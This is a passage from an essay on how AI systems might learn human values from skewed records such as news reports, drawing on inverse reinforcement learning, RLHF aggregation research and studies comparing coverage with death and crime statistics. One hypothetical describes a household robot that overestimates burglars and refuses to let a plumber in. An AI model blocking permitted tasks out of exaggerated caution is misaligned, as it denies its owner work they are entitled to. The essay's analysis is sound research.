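An accurate record of how people make office supplies when nobody is learning from them would therefore teach this robot less than her slightly odd demonstration does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in simulations of a robot learning its way around a grid, which they ran with 500 different reward functions. The robot learned little about the rest of the grid from a simulated expert that went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. It did better after learning from a simulated teacher that also visited the other good spots.

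Real people teach like this too. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked sixty people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Those who were just playing took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from their route wandered across several safe colours and sometimes looped back over them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the rewards better from these indirect routes. The researchers explain the principle with even numbers. Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a pupil who saw only the first set would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

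A person's example can mislead a robot that misjudges whether she is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, then sees a person on the pavement. If it thinks she is just walking, it should put the probability that the grass is forbidden at two-thirds. If it thinks she is teaching, it will be certain that the grass is forbidden.

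Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where a human and a robot share a payoff, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher does at least as much harm as mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. In their tests on demonstrations from the tile experiment, robots programmed to treat people as teachers did slightly worse even when people were trying to teach, though the difference could have been due to chance. Milli and Dragan suspect this is because people vary too much in how they teach.

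Journalists choose striking cases over typical ones, as teachers do, but for a different reason. The woman in the paperclip game chooses an odd act because she gains when the robot learns what she wants, whereas an editor gains when people read the paper. A machine that mistook a front page about a stabbing for an attempt to reveal how villagers weigh violence against peace would draw strong conclusions from everything the editor left out. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't make the literal reading safe here either, because it concerns people who choose their own acts, and editors select the acts of others. This work does support collecting untypical examples on purpose, from people who know what the machine is supposed to learn.

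### Learning norms from condemnation

News reports often include people's reactions to an act, which a bare list of acts leaves out. A report of a stabbing, for example, usually mentions the arrest, the grieving family and the sentence. A machine that read enough of these reports might greatly overestimate how often people stab each other and still learn that almost everyone thinks it is terrible. This is the best argument that a skewed record can teach values, and Russell relies on it when he points to the evidence about our attitudes.

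The log-odds result shows when the argument works. Suppose a machine is learning how people judge an act. The act is the situation, and the choice the machine has to explain is whether people condemn the act or let it pass. A newspaper that favours violent acts is selecting on situations, so even if it fills every page with violence, it doesn't bias what a reader learns about how people judge violence.

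Newspapers also select stories by the reaction they provoke, because outrage is itself news. Suppose villagers discover 100 lies in a year, of which 20 cause outrage and 80 are met with indifference. If the paper reports ten of the lies that caused outrage and one of the others, a reader would conclude that villagers condemn such lies 91% of the time, when they actually condemn only 20%. This hardly matters for violence, because if nine people in ten already condemn an act, exaggerating the condemnation still leaves the reader with the right verdict. The argument from condemnation is therefore strong for murder but weak for the minor faults that make up most of everyday morality, where people disagree or don't much care.

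Learning values from news fails altogether for wrongs that are too common to report. People interrupt each other, take credit for a colleague's idea and don't ring their mothers. Most people would agree that these are faults, but newspapers don't cover them, so a machine that learned only from news would find no condemnation of them. It would find no condemnation of eating breakfast either, and if it took silence for approval, it would put the faults and breakfast in the same category. Novels, advice columns and sermons are full of small faults, so a machine that read those as well as news would have to interpret silence much less often.

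Reading more text helps a machine less when it has to recognize a wrong that a whole society accepts. American newspapers once printed advertisements for the sale of enslaved people alongside notices for furniture. Abolitionists condemned slavery in print, but a machine that relied on the usual tone of those newspapers would have classed these sales as routine commerce.

A machine can learn correctly what people value and still act badly if it is wrong about how often things happen. A household robot might learn that people hate burglary but overestimate how common burglars are, and so refuse to let the plumber in. Its owner wants both safety and a working tap, and the right trade-off between them depends on how likely a stranger at the door is to be a burglar.

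How well a machine can learn norms from condemned behaviour is partly an empirical question. Researchers can study it by training models on stories with and without labels that mark the conduct as bad.

### Why a perfect sample would not be enough

Even if all these problems were solved, a complete and accurate record of everything the villagers did would still be a record of people whom Russell, in one set of slides, calls "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed". If a smoker lights up nine times out of ten when she feels a craving, the log-odds are 2.2, and under the noisily rational model this means that she strongly prefers smoking. Yet she may have spent years trying to give up. Even with perfect data, the model treats her habit as a preference because it allows for random mistakes but not for the same mistake made every day.

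*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines the same difficulty in simulation, using a driver who tends not to notice ice on the road. It reports that inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to recover this kind of decision-making, even from 100 of the driver's journeys in the same scenario. The program it tested could model a drive across the ice as random error or as the result of a reward for driving on ice, but not as a failure to notice the ice.

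A machine cannot learn people's irrationality along with their values from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns her wants into acts. Even if the machine knew what she would do in every situation, her behaviour would be compatible with every possible reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the same acts.

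The log-odds formula gives a small example. If *β* and all the rewards change sign, the minus signs cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The formula therefore predicts that a villager who loves tea and usually picks what she loves will buy as much of it as one who hates tea and usually picks what she hates.

Nobody would believe the second story, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can't reject it just by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's real values from their exact opposite.

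Some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are as simple as any explanation of it can be. One holds that she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another holds that she is perfectly rational and at each moment wants exactly what she is doing. A realistic account has to include much more, such as how far irrelevant numbers influence her. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from such cases that the realistic account is longer than the absurd ones, though they present this as a conjecture.

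People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree, so the result is less hopeless than it may sound. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. A machine needs some of these assumptions too. In the tea example, assuming that people usually choose what they like is enough to rule out the tea-hater. The smoker example needs a subtler assumption, perhaps that what she says on a calm morning counts for more than what she does at a party. No sampling method supplies that assumption, because it concerns how to interpret the data rather than which data to collect.

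Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a machine can't learn values from raw behaviour and needs at least some labelled examples, which someone has already interpreted for it. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. The condemnation in news could supply many such labels, but only if the machine can already interpret outrage. Speaking is also a kind of behaviour, so words need some interpretation too, but the assumption that people usually mean what they say is fairly mild.

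They also built a model to show what can go wrong when a machine predicts behaviour well. Each day, a system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and succeeds if she watches it to the end. Whether she does depends equally on how well the video suits her tastes and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, exploit her weaknesses. A system with complete information about her gets her to finish about 77% of its videos, but each day's recommendation leaves her on average about 2.4 units worse off, on the model's scale, than if she had done something else. A system that always chooses the video she would most enjoy gets her to finish only 46%, but leaves her about 3 units better off.

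Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas that produced these figures, so the exact numbers mean little. But the model shows that a perfect record of what people watch isn't the same as a record of what is good for them. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong advises teaching machines preferences that somebody has labelled as preferences.

### Pooling people who disagree

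The village's true log-odds of −6.9 describe the average encounter but may not describe any actual villager. All ten violent encounters might involve the same two brothers, while nobody else ever hits anyone. A machine that fitted one reward function to everybody would infer that each peaceful villager has a very slight taste for violence, and would badly underestimate the brothers' taste for it. Once a machine has to combine people who want different things, the number of each kind in the data matters.

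Developers face this whenever they train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually use the same log-odds formula to fit a reward function to people's comparisons, with two answers instead of two acts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the judgments depend on something the data leave out, which they call hidden context. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would prefer to read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, and poorer students lose information they badly need.

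Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the customers are well off and lose 1 unit each from reading about the grant, while the other 20% are poor and gain 20 each. Showing the information benefits the average customer by 3.2 units. But four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the log-odds are −1.4 and the fitted reward is negative. If more than half of the customers had been poor, the same method would have given a positive reward, so the result can depend on whether the sample of people is representative.

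Even a representative sample can't guarantee a good ranking. If poor students are a minority in the population as well, they will also be outvoted in a perfectly representative sample, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and not how much she cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data. This limitation has some advantage, since a method that gave full weight to strong feelings would give fanatics a lot of influence.

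With more than two answers to rank, the standard method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate scores points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward orders answers by the average share of comparisons that each would win against the others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats this equivalence as an established result. The equivalence means that the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included, and that people can gain by misstating their preferences, for instance by marking down a strong rival to the answer they want.

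Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a model should learn a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement that an average would hide. They tried this on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A standard model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to extract one. A model that learned ranges, and judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so for 13%, and it was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers. This method can show a developer that the raters disagree, but she still has to decide whose view should prevail.

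*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) addresses a separate question, how large a sample of opinions has to be. It treats alignment as a problem of democratic representation, in which nobody can ask every person about every issue. The machine receives a random sample of person-issue pairs and has to choose policies for everyone. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu proved that following the majority in a large enough sample comes close to the best result for the whole population. The required sample size depends on how precise the answer must be and how flexible the machine's policy is, and doesn't grow with the number of people. For issues with three or more options, Qiu's theorems, which resemble Kenneth Arrow's result about elections, show that no procedure based on a sample can have every property one would want.

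Qiu's reassuring result requires that the people in the sample be drawn at random from the population, so it doesn't apply when the data come from whoever happens to write things down. Qiu draws the issues, however, according to their importance, which need not match how often they come up. A question about when to call an ambulance can appear far more often in the sample than in life, as it does in the traveller's phrasebook. A sample used for learning judgments should therefore represent people in proportion, but not necessarily situations.

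Developers who don't know whom they have sampled may be able to recover some of that information afterwards. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that comparisons alone can narrow down the possible sizes of the different evaluator groups, and proposes a way to give each group influence in proportion to its size. This helps a minority among the evaluators, but not people who were left out of the sample.

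All of this assumes that the answers express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A representative panel would also include people who answer this way, in proportion to their share of the population.

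## How news coverage compares with counts of real events

The village newspaper and its reporting probabilities were invented. What editors look for determines how far real newspapers depart from official counts, and in which direction.

### What makes an event news

The best-known account of how news is selected is *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965). Galtung and Ruge compared the world to an enormous set of radio stations all broadcasting at once, and asked which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial. They proposed twelve factors that help an event become news. An event has a better chance if it is big, clear in meaning, culturally familiar, roughly in line with what people expect and, within those limits, rare or surprising. Stories already in the headlines tend to stay there, and editors will accept a weaker item if it balances the page. Galtung and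 Ruge thought that news, especially in the West, also favours powerful countries, powerful people, events that a particular person caused, and bad events.

Their remaining factor is timing. A daily paper suits events that begin and end between two issues, such as a murder. A dam takes much longer to build, so the paper covers only the inauguration. Galtung and Ruge used timing to help explain why so much news is bad, since bringing up a child takes many years and a fatal accident takes a moment. Much of what people value most, such as keeping a friendship going, is also slow and rarely produces anything to report.

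News is also selected more than once. Four foreign press agencies supplied about 87% of what four Norwegian newspapers printed about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Galtung and Ruge described a chain of seven or eight steps between an event and the printed page, and they expected people at every step to have much the same preferences. Even mild preferences would then compound quickly. If each of seven people doubled the odds of a bad event being chosen over a neutral one, together they would multiply those odds by 128.

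Galtung and Ruge presented all this as hypothesis and had no independent record of the three crises to compare with the coverage. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What is news?*, tested the twelve factors on 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers. Many of the stories had little connection with any event and dealt with issues, trends or speculation. Their own list of ten news values included celebrity, entertainment and good news, "such as rescues and cures". Harcup and O'Neill (2016), a follow-up with the same title, covered ten newspapers. Its revised list, which the podcast Bite Size Comms gives in ranked order, begins with exclusivity, bad news, conflict and surprise. Even the good news on these lists is not ordinary, because a rescue requires someone to be in danger. Lists based on published stories also can't show how many equally surprising or unpleasant events editors rejected.

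Readers are partly responsible for which news gets covered. Harcup and O'Neill cite an analysis of the five largest Dutch newspapers in which audience clicks affected the choice of news. The best evidence on what readers click comes from Upworthy, a website that specialised in stories people would share. It routinely tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, run between 2013 and 2015. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

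Headlines with sad words got more clicks, while those with joyful or fearful words got fewer, and angry words made no clear difference. Headlines with more moral words also got fewer clicks. This complicates learning values from text that has competed for attention, because headline writers often use moral words to express judgments.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that negative wording causes more clicks. But each experiment compared headlines for a single story, so the experiments don't measure how strongly readers prefer a story about a murder to one about blood pressure. An effect of 2% per word is also much smaller than the gaps researchers have found between coverage and events.

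### Causes of death

Deaths are the easiest events to check because American officials record one underlying cause for each. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), by Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu, compares US deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covers the twelve leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which get a lot of media attention. These fifteen causes accounted for 76% of the year's 3.1 million deaths. The researchers used Media Cloud, an open database of online news, to count the articles that mentioned each cause more than once.

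Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Strokes, diabetes, and lung, kidney and liver disease also got much less than their share. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

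The three outlets resembled one another far more than any of them resembled the death statistics. Fox News mentioned homicide a little more often, and the *New York Times* mentioned terrorism a little more often. Balancing left-wing and right-wing news in a training set would therefore do almost nothing to reduce this distortion.

Heart disease and cancer received about an eighth of the coverage that their share of deaths would suggest, while homicide received 43 times the coverage its share would suggest. The average homicide therefore received roughly 340 times as many mentions as the average death from heart disease or cancer. For terrorism the ratio is above 140,000. The village newspaper favours violence by 5,000 to 1, which falls between these two ratios.

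The terrorism ratio is very sensitive to the number of deaths, because that number is so small. Sixteen deaths out of 2.3 million is about 0.0007%, so terrorism needed only an eighth of the newspaper's coverage to reach a ratio of 18,000. If terrorists had killed 160 Americans and the coverage had stayed the same, the ratio would have been a tenth as large. The ratio also compares coverage of terrorism worldwide with American deaths. Acisu (2025), in a methodology document with the same title as the article, explains that reports on terrorism in foreign conflicts count, and in 2023 these presumably included many about Hamas's attack on Israel. The search terms for homicide are also broad enough to include a war report that used the words "kill" and "killing".

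Acisu's team got broadly the same shares when they counted articles with only a single mention, and when they searched more than 200 American news sources instead of three. The larger collection had more about cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less about terrorism. The mismatch also remained when they compared the coverage with deaths worldwide, since malaria and tuberculosis received almost no attention. None of these checks tested the keywords, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its exact size.

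Studies from the 1970s found the same bias. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein et al., 1978) counted the deaths that a local Oregon newspaper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, reported on 184 days in 1975. Of the 41 causes of death it tracked, 19 never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. The newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 111 from all diseases, although diseases killed about 92 times as many Americans as homicide did. Relative to the national figures, the newspaper reported homicides about 230 times as often as deaths from disease. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979), one of the first studies devoted to the subject, found a similar bias in another newspaper.

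The most extensive count covers 1999 to 2020. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 articles from major American news outlets for 14 causes of death, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Per death, homicide received about 100 times as many articles as heart disease, a smaller ratio than in 2023.

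Isch also found in *Death in the news* that coverage of a cause of death tended to change with the number of deaths, but changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Mentions of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths from it, while mentions of cancer were unrelated to cancer deaths. A record with a steady bias can still reveal a trend, as the Facebook vaccination surveys did to some extent. Isch's result suggests that news coverage usually can't, though this may be partly because deaths from chronic diseases change little from month to month, so there is little change for coverage to reflect.

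Newspaper coverage has followed deaths more closely in some cases. *Death and the Media* (2024) compares weekly articles about typhoid in major American newspapers between 1890 and 1938 with weekly deaths in six cities. Coverage rose when more people died, though deaths and cases did not fully account for it. The strength of this response changed after the cities cleaned up their water, so a correction based on the early coverage would have been wrong for the later years. *Online health information*, a study of British and American newspaper articles about health websites, supports an older suggestion that the deadliest diseases receive the most coverage. This is compatible with the other findings, because the largest distortion is in how much coverage disease receives relative to violence.

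News coverage matches deaths even less closely when deaths are sorted by the behaviour behind them. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, ranked underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet by deaths and by media attention. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.02, practically zero. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 and received the least media attention of all the causes ranked.

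These studies start from articles. Researchers who start from deaths can measure the reporting probability directly, and *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* does so for three Indian states. Newspapers had covered 61 of 155 suicide deaths, or 39%. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* reviews an Australian study in which the figure was only about 1%, and unusual and dramatic cases were over-represented. The two studies may have counted coverage differently, but using the Indian probability to reweight Australian news would probably still underestimate the number of suicides, perhaps by a factor of about 40.

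### Crime and ordinary conduct

Crime news is closer to what a value learner needs than news about heart attacks, because crimes are acts that a society has condemned in law, while heart attacks don't show how people treat one another. Content analyses usually compare what *Crime and Media* (2009) calls the "media picture" of crime with official statistics.

One such comparison covered 543 articles from eight of Britain's ten most-read national newspapers. Sexual crime's share of the coverage was nine times its share of crime in the official figures, and violent crime's was two and a half times. Acquisitive crime, such as theft and burglary, received only a quarter of its official share. Going by the official figures, a sexual crime was therefore about 36 times as likely as an acquisitive one to be the subject of an article. The true ratio is probably lower, because many victims of sexual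 offences never go to the police, and statistics based on police records leave those offences out. Such statistics may therefore need correcting before anyone uses them to adjust for the distortion in newspapers.

American findings are similar. Researchers who compared two Houston newspapers with police figures for September 1973 concluded that a newspaper was a poor guide to which crimes were common and how likely anyone was to become a victim. Dailey and Wenger (2016), in *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting*, studied six daily newspapers from the places with the highest and lowest crime rates. The stories were mostly about violence, greatly underreported nonviolent crime, and nearly always treated a crime as an isolated incident. Wenger and Dailey (2014) found in *Crime Beat*, an earlier report on the project, that 65% of the stories cited only one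 source. Such stories would give a machine little evidence about why someone committed a crime or what the neighbours thought of it.

The amount of crime news may be more informative than the mix. In the same study, the newspaper in Camden, New Jersey, long one of the most violent cities in the country, printed 165 crime stories, while the one in prosperous Naperville, Illinois, printed 26. But studies are hard to compare. A review of 36 content analyses found that crime made up between 1.6% and 33.5% of newspaper content, and much of that range probably exists because researchers defined crime differently.

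Coverage can also rise while crime falls. Loo's *Creating a Crime Wave* compares American news coverage in the 1990s with crime statistics and opinion polls. There was an unprecedented wave of crime stories while crime was falling, and in 1994 Americans for the first time named crime as the country's most important problem. A machine that estimated violence from the number of stories would have inferred that Americans were becoming more violent.

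Sacco and Fair, in *Images of Legal Control*, summarise older content analyses that found that crime news overrepresented violence and underrepresented minor theft, corporate crime and white-collar crime. Other reviews add that offenders and victims in the news tend to be older and of higher status than those the courts deal with. An AI system that had learned about wrongdoing from newspapers would know much more about murder than about padded expense claims, which it would be far more likely to encounter as an office assistant.

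Content analysis provides even less information about ordinary cooperation. None of these studies counts it, and nobody keeps records of neighbours borrowing and returning ladders as the police do of thefts. Galtung and Ruge's factors suggest that newspapers would print almost nothing about the ladders, since returning one is a small, expected and harmless act that rarely involves anyone famous.

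Some cooperation gets into the news as background. A report of a house fire may mention the neighbours who took the family in, and a court report describes people following the court's rules. A machine could learn from these details that people help one another and often follow procedures, but most of the examples would show them doing so after something had gone wrong.

### Flukes in a large world

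News may also become less informative as the population it draws on grows. Gwern's essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* starts from a saying about coincidences, that the average person can expect a "miracle" about once a month. In a world of eight billion people, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to each person in a month will happen about eight times a month. If the media can find all of these events, they can fill the news with true stories that are all flukes.

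Gwern imagines hearing ten stories of bad behaviour in a village of 100 people. A listener can learn something about the villagers from them, because even if each story concerns a different person, they involve a tenth of the population. Ten stories from a "global village" of ten billion may involve only the most extreme one-billionth, and Gwern thinks a listener would learn essentially nothing about everyone else. Accurate reporting doesn't solve this problem, which resembles the extremity bias that Mohseni and colleagues simulated, except that the cut-off rises with the population. A newspaper with room for 50 stories can cover the most extreme 1 in 200 people in a town of 10,000, but only the most extreme 1 in 160 million people in the world.

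Rare events can also have odd causes. Gwern's main example is a series of antisemitic incidents in the United States after the 2016 election, which many people blamed on Donald Trump's supporters. A hoaxer in Israel was responsible for many of the incidents, and a left-wing journalist for some of the rest. A reader who inferred from them that the attitudes of millions of people had changed would have been relying on the behaviour of a handful.

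The argument works best for viral stories and bizarre motives, and less well for most of the coverage that researchers have counted. Americans commit thousands of homicides every year, so a newspaper that gives homicide 43 times its share of the coverage is still describing something that regularly happens. Local newspapers draw on small populations, so they have fewer flukes to report. Flukes can also be useful for learning judgments, because a horrified reaction is typical even when the act is one in a billion.

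Gwern suggests several remedies, some of them playful. If a murder gets a headline, a year with 50 fewer murders should get 50 headlines about the people who weren't killed. Anyone who writes a page about one person whose dandruff cleared up after a treatment should write 100 pages about a trial in which it failed 100 people. Both proposals would reweight coverage by the number of people involved, though the result would be very dull to read.

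### What the comparisons leave out

Counting articles gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item on page nine. Lichtenstein and colleagues also measured space, and found that the Oregon newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and gave homicide about 15 times as much space. One murder can also lead to an article about the crime, another about the arrest and several about the trial, whereas someone who dies of heart disease gets an obituary at most. The ratio of 340 for 2023 therefore combines the chance that a death is covered with the number of articles about it. An analyst who wanted to reweight the coverage would have to separate the two.

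The tone differs too. Isch found that the sentiment of articles about homicide, terrorism and other sensational risks was more negative than that of articles about chronic illness. He also labelled the remedies in 1,540 articles. Those on sensational risks often discussed policy, such as gun laws, while those on chronic illness concentrated on what individuals could do, such as exercising or losing weight. A machine could easily learn from this coverage that society is responsible for dealing with violence, but that patients are responsible for dealing with their own diabetes. Matching the number of articles to the number of deaths would not change that lesson, and might reinforce the part about diabetes.

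A cause's share of deaths is also a poor measure of how much attention it deserves. Murder, for example, has a culprit, and its victims are often young. In an earlier discussion quoted by Owen (2019), Ritchie argued that some imbalance makes sense because information can prevent deaths, and wondered how much anyone could say about kidney disease to an audience that expects updates every minute. In 2003, SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people in the United States but generated more than 100,000 media reports, which *It Takes Two to Tango* describes as an example of sensationalism. Some of the coverage surely was sensationalist, but a new infectious disease can kill far more people if everyone ignores it, so a low death toll doesn't prove that the attention was wasted.

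A value learner might even use the excess coverage as evidence of what people value. People presumably write and read more about murder than about heart disease partly because they find murder more horrifying. But novelty, convenient timing and famous names also attract coverage, so a learner that treated attention as a measure of concern would greatly overestimate how much people care about celebrities' divorces and underestimate how much they care about their own kidney health.

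Newspaper editors don't claim that their coverage is a representative sample, and Our World in Data's researchers don't want it to be. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a newspaper that covered causes of death in proportion to the number of people they kill would print much the same headline each morning and soon go out of business. The researchers concede that their own publication doesn't exactly match the scale of the world's problems either.

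The researchers think the mismatch matters because readers easily mistake the news for a representative picture of the world. More than 80% of people in surveys from several countries say they follow the news to find out what is going on around them, and Americans who often get local crime news are more likely to be extremely worried about crime. The researchers also worry that the news hides slow improvement, which doesn't happen on any particular day. For example, violent crime in the United States has fallen a great deal since the early 1990s, and deaths from childhood cancer have plummeted over fifty years.

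## What people infer about the world from the news

Mohseni and colleagues simulated readers who took every report at face value, so selective reporting was bound to mislead them. Real readers might do better, because they know that newspapers are more likely to report a murder than a quiet evening, and they can compare the headlines with their own lives. Psychologists and pollsters have studied for decades how much this helps, mostly by asking people about death and crime, where they can check the answers against official figures.

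### Guessing what people die of

The best-known study is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, the 1978 paper that also counted the deaths reported in an Oregon newspaper. The researchers arranged 41 causes of death into 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. They considered the members of the League, a civic group, to be among the best-informed people in town.

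Both groups usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet about four in five people in each group chose accidents. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many. The League members picked the deadlier cause slightly more often than the students, but were not significantly better at judging how much deadlier it was.

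The researchers then asked other students to estimate how many people died each year from each cause, and gave them one correct figure to start from. Students who were told that road accidents killed about 50,000 people estimated, on average, that botulism killed 379, when the real figure was about 2. They put heart disease at 25,900, when it was 738,000. This tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones may have little to do with the news. People may simply start from a middling number and not adjust it enough.

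The researchers then looked at the errors that remained after they allowed for the flattening. Students gave higher estimates for homicide, floods, tornadoes and road accidents than for other causes of similar frequency, and lower ones for diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. The students who started from the road-accident figure thought that homicide killed about 8,400 people a year and diabetes about 2,100. The true figures were about 18,900 and 39,000, so they underestimated even homicide, a heavily publicised cause, but underestimated diabetes by far more. The remaining errors correlated at nearly 0.6 with the number of deaths from each cause that the Oregon newspaper reported.

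However, the students' estimates were much less distorted than the newspaper's coverage. Relative to disease, the newspaper exaggerated homicide by a factor of about 230, while the students exaggerated it by a factor of only about 10, and the flattening explains some of that. Either the students discounted most of what they read or they relied on something else.

People can judge frequencies quite well when they learn from a fairer sample. In another experiment, the researchers asked students to judge how much more common one English word was than another, or one occupation than another. The correlation between the judged and true ratios was 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, compared with 0.69 for causes of death. Readers see thousands of words a day, in roughly the proportions people write them. The researchers suggest that people did worse on causes of death because they encounter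 fewer deaths and hear about a biased selection of them.

Textbooks have cited the 1978 study as proof that the news distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that the original researchers never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death differently from undramatic ones. He ran that test on the original data and on two later datasets, one German and one Swiss, that also included people's estimates and a measure of coverage. He ranked the causes by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates, and checked whether dramatic causes ranked too high.

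The media in all three countries ranked dramatic causes of death too high, but only the American students of the 1970s also ranked them too high. The German and Swiss estimates were roughly 5 to 15 times as probable if drama made no difference as if it did. When Pachur added eight more datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage, the overall result leaned towards no difference but was inconclusive.

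People's rankings did follow how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew. This makes statistical sense. Anyone's circle of acquaintances is small and unrepresentative in many ways, but people rarely enter it because of how they will die, whereas a newspaper usually learns of a stranger because someone has killed him. Pachur concludes that people consider where their examples come from and give less weight to those from the media.

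He acknowledges that ranks are a coarse measure. Someone who overestimated homicide deaths tenfold would make no error in rank unless this moved homicide past another cause. People also can't learn much about very rare causes from their acquaintances, since hardly anyone knows a person who died in a tornado. Still, the link between news coverage and people's errors is clearly less reliable than the textbooks suggest.

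### Surveys about crime

Personal experience is much less useful for judging whether crime is rising across a whole country. Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* reports that in 23 of the 27 surveys Gallup had conducted since 1993, at least 60% of Americans said there was more crime than the year before. Over the same period, the violent crime rate fell by nearly half. USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026) reports that it has fallen in all but six years since 1991, so someone who ignored the news and answered "down" every time would have been right far more often than the public.

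In *Perception and Reality*, a report for the think tank the Council on Criminal Justice, Lopez and Graham (2026) examine other possible influences on these beliefs, such as the racial diversity of people's neighbourhoods and their optimism about money. They also found that public concern follows large changes in the homicide rate more closely than changes in crime generally, according to the Kansas Press Association's *Americans’ views on crime often diverge from actual crime trends, report says* (2026). This could be because people learn about crime from newspapers that focus on murder, or because they sensibly worry more about murder than about less serious crimes.

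Americans worry much less about crime near home than about crime in the country as a whole. In October 2025, 49% said that crime was an extremely or very serious problem in the country, but only 12% said so of their own area. The gap has averaged 43 percentage points since 2000, according to Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*. In a survey of 113,000 people at the time of the November 2026 midterm elections, very few respondents considered crime a major problem in their own community, while most considered it a big problem in big cities (Asher, 2026, *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime*).

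These answers could all be accurate, because a few places account for much of the crime. But people's ideas about other places are often inaccurate. The crime analyst Jeff Asher found little resemblance between how safe Americans think 16 large cities are and the violent crime recorded there. This is probably because people judge their own streets partly by walking down them, but have to judge other people's streets by hearsay. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans at least sometimes get local crime news from friends, family and neighbours, about as many as get it from local news outlets. What friends pass on is also selective, because people don't call each other to report that no crime happened.

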